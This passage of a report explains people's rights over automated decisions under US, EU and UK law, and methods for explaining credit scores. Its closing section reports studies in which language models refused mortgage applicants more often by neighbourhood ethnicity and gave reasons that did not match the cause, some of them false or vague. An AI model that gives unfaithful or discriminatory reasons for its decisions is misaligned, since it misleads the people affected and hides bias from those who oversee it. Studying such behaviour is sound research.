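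A business must also let people opt out and have their case decided another way, or else offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring and admissions, the business need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A program that marks a coding test might qualify, but one whose score includes cultural fit seems less likely to, because it measures more than ability. The employer will be the first to judge whether its software qualifies, and a rejected applicant may have trouble challenging that judgment without evidence of how the software performs for other people.

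The table shows what an applicant could expect if an AI agent helped an employer reject her. The FCRA column assumes that an outside company supplied a score and that courts treat the score as a consumer report. The Colorado column is based on the statute, and the final rules may add to it.

| | FCRA | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | California, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Makes no difference | Rights apply if the software materially influenced a human's decision | Rights apply only if the software replaced or substantially replaced human judgment |
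| Before the decision | The employer needs her permission and must give her the report before rejecting her | A notice, which can be a public posting | A fuller notice of how the software works and of any right to opt out |
| After the decision | A notice that names the company behind the report | A description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days | On request, the output and how the employer used it |
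| Correcting data | The company behind the report must investigate, usually within 30 days | Factual errors only, not scores or opinions | A separate right under the state's privacy law |
| Human review | None | Yes, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
| Who can enforce | The applicant and regulators, though many courts bar private suits over the notice after rejection | The attorney general | State authorities |

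## What rights do European and UK law give people over automated decisions?

EU law bars organisations from letting software alone make important decisions about people, unless one of three exceptions applies. Even then, the affected person can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Two court rulings since 2023 have brought some credit scores under this ban and given people a right to an explanation. Much of the protection does not apply if a human plays a meaningful part in the decision, although newer EU laws cover some of those cases. The UK lifted its general ban in February 2026 but kept the rights to respond.

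### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. Article 22 would therefore apply to an AI agent that screens job applications and sends out the rejections itself.

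The law is less clear when a recruiter signs off the agent's choices. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be "not a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22 still applies to an employer whose recruiter approves every rejection without reading the applications. It probably doesn't apply if the recruiter reads them and still agrees with the software nearly every time, as many participants did in the hiring experiments described earlier.

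An organisation may let software decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The authorities' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to produce a shortlist. In Colorado, an employer could cite the number of applicants as a reason not to offer human review. Under the GDPR, that number may justify the automation, but each rejected applicant keeps her rights to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The employer does not have to change its decision, but it generally has to respond to her request within a month, or three if it is complex.

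### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 can cover a company that only supplies scores, if lenders rely heavily on those scores when they make the final decision. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

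The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because it played a determining role in whether the person got credit. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

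The Court asked whether software alone had produced the score, so Article 22 still applies when a bank employee makes the final choice but nearly always follows the score. The lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful, since national law may authorise it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether German law does so.

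The same reasoning could apply when one company's AI agent relies on another's. Suppose a screening company's agent researches job applicants and rates each one from 1 to 5, and an employer's agent uses the ratings to choose whom to interview. If the employer's agent rejects nearly everyone rated 1 or 2, the rating itself is probably a decision. The screening company would then need an exception and would have to give the applicant an explanation.

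But the employer's agent might weigh the rating alongside a dozen other things, such as a writing sample and replies from former managers. The rating would then not play a determining role, so the employer's rejection would be the only decision, and the employer would have to explain it without knowing how the screening company arrived at the rating. This is nearly the gap the Court wanted to close. An agent may also rely on the rating for one applicant and ignore it for the next. OQ could point to a finding about how banks generally behaved, but a single rejected applicant has little chance of establishing such a pattern.

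### What an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The agency still disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied.

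CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice chose a simpler standard when asked how much of this the GDPR requires. A person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the software used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The company must provide the explanation however complex the system is. For a credit profile, it may be enough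 to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" matter because the explanation CK received did not fit the decision. The Court held that the agency had to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had given her. In this report's terms, she was entitled to a faithful explanation. The Court tied this to her right to contest the decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision.

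The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, the Court held, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Colorado's statute, by comparison, leaves that decision to the company.

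Under this ruling, an employer could not satisfy a rejected applicant by sending her the log of its agent's 200 steps. It would need a short account that matched what the agent did, which may be difficult to produce. Nor could it refuse just by saying that its supplier's methods are secret, because it would have to put that claim before an authority or court. But an employer that never received the information from its supplier would have nothing to hand over. The court did not address this situation, because Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment itself. To be able to explain its decisions, an employer would have to require its suppliers, by contract, to keep records and share them.

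CK needed more than five years after her first court victory to get this answer. Cases can move faster now that the standard is clearer. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for breaking Article 22. The case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

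Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud. For example, it looked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found that no human took part in the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in the temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. The regulator treated even the temporary suspensions as significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

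Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If it is right about deactivations, the most serious finding is wrong. Its point about brief suspensions is a weaker defence, because it does not show that a human made the decision. Uber also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The European Data Protection Board agrees that the violations have stopped.

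Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one reason for deactivation in one year, so more drivers must have been affected over the whole period if the authority's findings are correct. The fine could be so large compared with the number of drivers because the authority based it on Uber's turnover in 2025.

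The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but it does little for the drivers, who complained in 2020 and get none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. Unlike Colorado's new law, the GDPR lets people sue for harm caused by a violation.

### A right to review for refused borrowers

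The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a stronger right than Article 22 does. It covers most non-mortgage consumer loans of up to €100,000 and applies from 20 November 2026 through each member state's own law. Article 18(8) gives a consumer rights whenever the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It omits the word "solely", so the borrower is still covered if a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a computed score.

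She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her that she has a right to human intervention. If it rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and, where it used automated processing, explain how to contest the decision.

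This comes closer to what Julie Miller needed than the FCRA does, because she could have asked the bank itself for a review and shown it that the debts belonged to someone else, though the bank could still have refused her. The directive also bars lenders from using social networks as an outside source for these assessments, so a lender's agent could not search an applicant's posts for signs of unreliability.

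A second EU right to human intervention is much weaker. Since 19 June 2026, rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers who are dealing with a chatbot or another online tool ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The purpose is to help them understand the product. For example, a customer buying travel insurance could ask a person whether the policy covers skiing. If the insurer's AI agent then declines to insure her, the rule does not require the employee she spoke to to reopen the decision, or the insurer to give that employee the authority to do so.

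### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain clearly the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

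Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision. It would therefore help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read an agent's ranking, even though she might have no claim under Article 22. But it gives her a right only to an explanation, not to a review, and it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 also depends on whether the AI's use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education, public benefits, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. The entry on creditworthiness excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so a customer whose bank freezes her account because an agent suspects fraud is unlikely to get an explanation. The same is true of someone whose motor insurer flags her claim, because the list does not mention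 motor insurance. Both would have to rely on Article 22 and show that software alone made a decision that affected them significantly. Someone who doesn't know she was flagged may never get the chance to show this.

An employer might also use a general-purpose agent for hiring, even though its developer never intended that use. The Act treats a company that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose as the system's provider, which gives the company heavier duties.

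| | GDPR Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Creditworthiness assessments for most consumer loans | Significant, harmful decisions based on listed high-risk AI |
| If a human makes the final decision | Usually no rights, unless the human's role is a token one or a score largely settles the outcome | Rights still apply | Right still applies |
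| Explanation | Yes, through the GDPR's right of access | Yes | Yes |
| Review of the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest | Yes, by the lender | None |

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. But in June 2026, lawmakers approved changes that included a delay for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III. Deployers also have a separate duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, lists that duty among the provisions with new dates.

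Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the delayed duties, so a rejected applicant could argue that the article has applied since August. A deployer could answer that there are no high-risk systems under Annex III until the rules that define them take effect. A person who needs an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR or, for a loan, the Consumer Credit Directive.

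### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. Companies may now let software alone make significant decisions without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using personal data and must provide safeguards.

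Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into law a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidelines. Anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. A government minister can use regulations under Article 22D to specify what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, so the scope of the rights could change without a new Act of Parliament.

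Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions based even partly on sensitive data. AI agents could trigger these limits by accident because, unlike a scoring formula with fixed inputs, they can process whatever an applicant writes. If an applicant's letter explains a gap in her work history by mentioning cancer treatment, and the employer's agent counts the gap against her, it may have based the rejection partly on health data. The employer would then generally need her explicit consent, or a legal basis involving a substantial public interest.

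Article 22C requires the company to give the person information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A rejected applicant in Manchester therefore has much the same rights after a decision as one in Munich. But in Munich, the employer must first be able to justify letting software decide, and a regulator can fine it for failing to do so even if no applicant complains.

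UK courts may also disagree with EU courts about who made the decision. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both came after Brexit, so UK courts can take them into account but don't have to follow them. A UK credit agency could still argue that its score is only a step towards a lender's decision.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The EU may move in the UK's direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change might matter most to employers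 and lenders, who could automate more decisions without having to show that human staff could not handle them.

Member states soon resisted the proposal. A draft compromise from early 2026 appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists changes on biometric data and AI training but none to Article 22.

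Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Parliament and the Council cannot start negotiating a final text until Parliament has a position. Article 22 still applies as it stood when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

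## What can the reasons computed from a scoring model tell a person?

The reasons computed from a scoring model can show a person which factors lowered her score or what she could change to get a different result, but not whether the data behind the score was right. Lenders can compute reasons in two main ways. One is to rank the factors that lowered the score, which suits the lists of principal reasons in US credit notices. The other is to find the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Both are more useful to someone who wants to succeed next time than to someone who wants to show that a refusal was wrong.

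### Ranking the factors

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 500:

score = 700 − 200u − 30m − 50um

Here u is the share of available credit that an applicant is using, and m is the number of payments she has missed. Because of the last term, a missed payment lowers the score more if she is also using a lot of her credit. Nora uses 90% of her credit, and her file shows two missed payments. She scores 370, and the lender refuses her.

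To find its reasons, the lender compares Nora with a reference applicant it would approve, who uses 30% of her credit, has missed no payments and scores 640. Nora scores 270 points lower, and the lender has to divide those points between credit use and missed payments. The split depends on which factor it changes first.

| Change from the reference to Nora | Points if changed first | Points if changed second | Average |
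|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use rises from 30% to 90% | −120 | −180 | −150 |
| Missed payments rise from 0 to 2 | −90 | −150 | −120 |

The averages add up to the full 270 points. They are called baseline Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, proposed the baseline version. For a model with n factors, the share of factor k is:

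share of k = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

S is any group of factors that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in it. v(S) is the score of an imaginary applicant who has Nora's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the others. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S change before k does.

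Nair, Feng and colleagues applied this method to credit refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo, using simulated data, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their model predicted a 29.4% chance of default for one declined applicant and 1.6% for the reference. They measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of default. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for about 31%, so a notice would list those two. The method needs a score for every mixture of the two people's values, and the number of mixtures doubles with each extra factor. Nair and colleagues therefore suggest treating closely related factors, such as several measures of late payment, as one.

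The formula does not determine who the reference should be. Suppose the lender compared Nora with someone who had only just passed, with a score of 540, and who used 80% of their credit and had no missed payments. Nora's credit use would then account for 25 points and her missed payments for 145. The order of her reasons would reverse, even though her record and the formula were the same.

The leading reason for a denial may often depend on which approved applicants the person is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared simulated declined applicants with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers most similar to each applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of the declined applicants. In one example, chosen as a pronounced case, the applicant had a recent serious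 delinquency and used 53% of her credit. The random group also used 53% on average, so delinquency came out as her main problem. The similar group had all been delinquent too but used only 27%, so her credit use came first. Errors in the fitted model changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants, so the choice of comparison group mattered far more.

### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

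Nora's refusal has two simple counterfactuals. She would have scored 502 if she had used 46% of her credit, or 520 if she had missed no payments. With one missed payment, she would have scored 445 and still have been refused.

Software that looks for the smallest change has to compare cutting her credit use with removing her missed payments, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. If the lender treats 20 percentage points of credit use as equal to one missed payment, removing the missed payments is the smaller change, but at 30 points, cutting her credit use is smaller. Lenders usually set these scales from the spread of values in their own data, which is little guide to what an applicant would find easy.

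*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four hidden assumptions, one of which is that such scales are adequate. Another is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who is told to earn $5,000 more might take a better-paid job, but that resets her length of employment, which the model may also score. A third is that nothing else in the person's life depends on the same factor. Advice to stay longer in a job is poor for someone who needs the health insurance that another employer offers.

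The last assumption is about the model, which the lender may retrain before she has finished making the change. Increasing something that counts in her favour may also stop helping after a certain point. For example, a model could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. And a change that qualifies her for an expensive loan may not qualify her for a cheaper one.

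Barocas and colleagues also make these criticisms of ranked reasons, and add that any short list gives the lender power, because the lender decides what to leave out. For instance, the lender could describe how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. To choose in the applicant's interest, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would itself be intrusive.

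Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that ranked reasons can be useless as advice. In one case, they used SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, to rank the factors behind a credit model's refusal of one person. Each of the top four factors, which included age, either could not be changed or would not have helped if changed alone. A change in either monthly income or having multiple credit lines, both outside the top four, could have reversed the refusal.

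They propose instead to score each factor by the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. If Nora can change her credit use in steps of ten percentage points, five of the ten other levels would get her approved, so credit use scores 0.5. She can't undo a missed payment, so missed payments score zero. A notice built this way would mention only her credit use.

### When the missed payments belong to someone else

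Suppose that another woman with Nora's name missed those two payments. Nora's corrected score is 520, and she should have been approved. Both methods would still produce the figures above, because they take the data in the file as given. The 120 points for missed payments accurately reflect how the formula treated the record, even though the record is false.

Recourse and contestation therefore lead to different advice. If Nora has a credit limit of $10,000, recourse means repaying $4,400 to make up for someone else's missed payments, while contestation means getting those missed payments removed from her record and the refusal reversed.

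The ranking at least gives her a clue. If the notice lists missed payments and she knows she has never missed one, she can ask to see the file. But there are dozens of factors and the notice is limited to about four reasons, so the factor with the error may not be listed. A notice designed only for recourse would leave out missed payments because she can't change them. Cheon and colleagues recognise that US notices are also meant to expose errors and discrimination, but they designed their scores for recourse.

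The two purposes conflict most sharply when nothing a person could change would alter the decision. Cheon and colleagues describe a model that refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. They suggest that companies could withhold explanations in such cases and alert developers or regulators. That would spare people useless advice, but a 65-year-old would not learn that she was refused because of her age, and she may have the best grounds of anyone for a challenge.

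### What evidence could overturn a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods give very weak evidence to a person challenging a decision. At best, they show that the model makes a mistake "somewhere" near her case.

For example, a counterfactual might show that the model would approve someone almost identical to Nora. If people that similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Similar people sometimes should get different answers, though. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

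Another popular method, LIME, fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around one loan applicant's data. The formula might show that asking for a larger loan raises her chance of approval. That looks like a fault in the model, but it may affect only applicants whose data are similar to hers.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is proof that the data was wrong, for example that it included a court record belonging to someone else with the same name. Nora would need to see the data and test the corrected version on the model, because not every correction changes the outcome. If the cut-off were 550, she would still be refused with the missed payments removed.

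A challenger could also point out that models with the same overall accuracy can produce different decisions about the same person, because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would refuse Nora and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. This is a good reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, since the 70 may be right.

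The remaining kind is evidence that the model never used. A student accused of cheating can show her drafts and notes, and the job applicant described earlier can explain that she stopped work to care for a parent. Rerunning the model won't help the applicant if it has no input for that reason, so a person has to weigh her explanation.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this, including a limited number of tests on the model. The Court of Justice asked for less in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. To provide all of it, companies would have to train extra models, answer more submissions and risk exposing trade secrets.

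### The case for counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations were proposed partly to help people contest decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a right to correct data is hard to use if nobody has to tell the person which data affected the decision. A counterfactual identifies at least some of that data. If Nora learned that she would have been approved with no missed payments, she would know at once that something was wrong.

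*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defends a limited version of this argument. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation gives a person enough to demand a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. That difference explains much of their apparent disagreement. A suspicious result near Nora's case could justify having somebody check her refusal, even though it would not prove that the refusal was wrong.

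Counterfactuals are strongest in discrimination cases, where "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is powerful evidence by itself. Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over personality tests. Besides showing that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would have needed to show that his illness lowered his result and did not affect his ability to do the job.

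It can be hard for a person to get the counterfactual that would reveal an error. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an outdated record overstates her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can see that she already meets it. But the bank could also truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would teach her nothing about the error. A company that wants to avoid challenges has a reason to choose the less revealing answer.

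Sending every counterfactual is not practical either. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but would still have rejected as a white woman or a Black man. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test changes to several characteristics at once as well as to each one alone, and five characteristics already make 31 such combinations, including the single ones.

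Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The limit is necessary because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money but don't settle how much it is reasonable to spend.

For plain data errors, they recommend that the company take the simpler step of showing people their record and asking whether it is right. This would have helped Nora more than any explanation. Once she had seen the two missed payments, she could have learned from a single query to the model that removing them led to approval.

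### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A faithful explanation of a score accurately describes how the model treated a person's data, but the data itself may be false. A person challenging the score still needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could lead her to check the wrong entry. Sundararajan and Najmi found that some versions of the Shapley method can produce unfaithful explanations by giving weight to factors the model doesn't use. The baseline version always gives such factors zero weight.

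Researchers can test whether an explanation of a score is faithful by changing the scoring model's inputs and watching the score. This is harder to do with the explanations a language model writes of its own decisions. Even for scoring models, the tests can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compared eight tests. Some check whether the numbers in an explanation match the changes in the score. Others check whether the score moves when the factors named in the explanation change, or whether it stays steady when everything else changes.

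An example from the paper shows how two tests can conflict. An applicant has four problems. Missed payments add 3 to her risk, measured in log-odds, and credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high credit use add 4, but only when they occur together. Baseline Shapley values split that 4 equally, giving each problem 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and credit inquiries. This notice can be compared with one that names missed payments and high credit use.

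| Test | Missed payments and inquiries | Missed payments and credit use | More faithful notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the named factors with the reference's values: how much risk disappears? | 5.5 | 7 | Missed payments and credit use |
| Replace all the other factors instead: how much risk remains? | 5.5 | 3 | Missed payments and inquiries |

Both tests are sound. One measures how much the result depended on the named factors, and the other how far those factors could produce it by themselves. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for accuracy can't determine which test matters, because a list of factors doesn't specify how they are supposed to relate to the result. The choice of test has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

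They then apply this to the Wells Fargo method and conclude that a credit notice should compare the applicant with a reference applicant near the cut-off, because she needs to know where she fell short of approval. The official commentary on Regulation B supports this, since one of the methods it describes uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant. In Nora's case, a reference near the cut-off would have put the mistaken entry at the top of the list.

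They find no equally clear answer for factors that act together. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the notice in their example then omits credit use. If the credit use were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower her risk by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

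A lender that says its notices are faithful therefore tells people little unless it also says which test it used and whom it compared applicants with. Two lenders with identical models could send Nora different reasons, and both could reasonably argue that they had complied with Regulation B.

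## Can an AI agent give true and usable reasons for its own decision?

An AI agent can always write a reason for its decision, but nobody can yet rely on that reason to show what caused the decision. Explanations are more dependable when something other than the language model makes the decision. The best commercial models usually explain fixed rules well enough for a person to act on the explanation, although they make mistakes when many rules apply at once. Models can also reproduce computed reasons almost perfectly.

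The evidence differs for each of these arrangements, because the language model has a different job in each.

| What decides | What the language model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | An account of its own decision | A landlord's agent rejects a tenant and explains why |
| Fixed rules | An explanation based on the rules and the application | A housing agency's software refuses a family, and a chatbot explains the refusal |
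| A scoring model | A readable version of reasons that other software has computed | A lender's software ranks the factors behind a low score, and a language model turns them into a letter |

### When the model explains its own decision

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, by generating likely words, so the explanation need not match what led to the decision.

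Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, looked for mismatches in mortgage decisions. They took real applications that US lenders had refused in 2023 and gave each one to a language model in two versions. Both versions had the same applicant income, debts and loan, and differed only in the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and, slightly, its income level. The model had to approve or refuse the application and pick its reasons from nine standard codes that lenders use. The researchers ran 8,373 pairs through four models.

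Three of the four models refused the same applicants more often when the neighbourhood had more minority residents. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications when the researchers changed the neighbourhood to a mostly White one.

A model adapted for finance gave credit history as a reason in about half of its refusals in Georgia, although the applications contained no credit history. It gave this reason more often for mostly Black neighbourhoods (52.6%) than for the matching White ones (45.9%). An applicant who received it might order her credit report and look for errors, even though the report had played no part in the refusal.

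Another model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the White versions. None of the nine codes covers the make-up of a neighbourhood, so "Other" may sometimes have been the most accurate choice. But an applicant can't dispute "Other", and it probably wouldn't be specific enough for Regulation B.

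Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. The researchers compared the two versions in 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. Without a fairness instruction, the models gave "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 combinations. When told to follow fair-lending law, they did so in 35.

The models' codes also matched the lenders' poorly. Of the codes that either the model or the lender chose for an application, both chose only 21% to 40% on average. This does not prove that the models misreported their reasons, since a model may refuse an applicant on different grounds from a lender.

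All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The applications also lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The size of these gaps is therefore weak evidence about the large models that a lender would be more likely to use.

Another way to test a stated reason is to fix the problem it describes and ask again. Rastogi did this with quiz questions, mostly about films and people, in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). A model chose among several candidates with short profiles, then named something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead did not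 change its choice.

Results across all the questions were mixed. For three models choosing among four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Three other models showed no clear difference, and neither did the first three when they had six candidates. The strongest result was that irrelevant sentences changed the choice more when Rastogi added them to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. Some of the apparent response to a missing fact may therefore come from the extra text about that candidate, whatever it contains.

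About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact they called missing. If an employer's agent made this mistake, the applicant could point to the line in her CV. That might still not get her an interview, because the complaint may not have been the reason for her rejection. The six models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for larger ones.

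### Whether written reasoning reveals more

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company might hope to find the true reason for a decision there, since the model wrote it before the decision.

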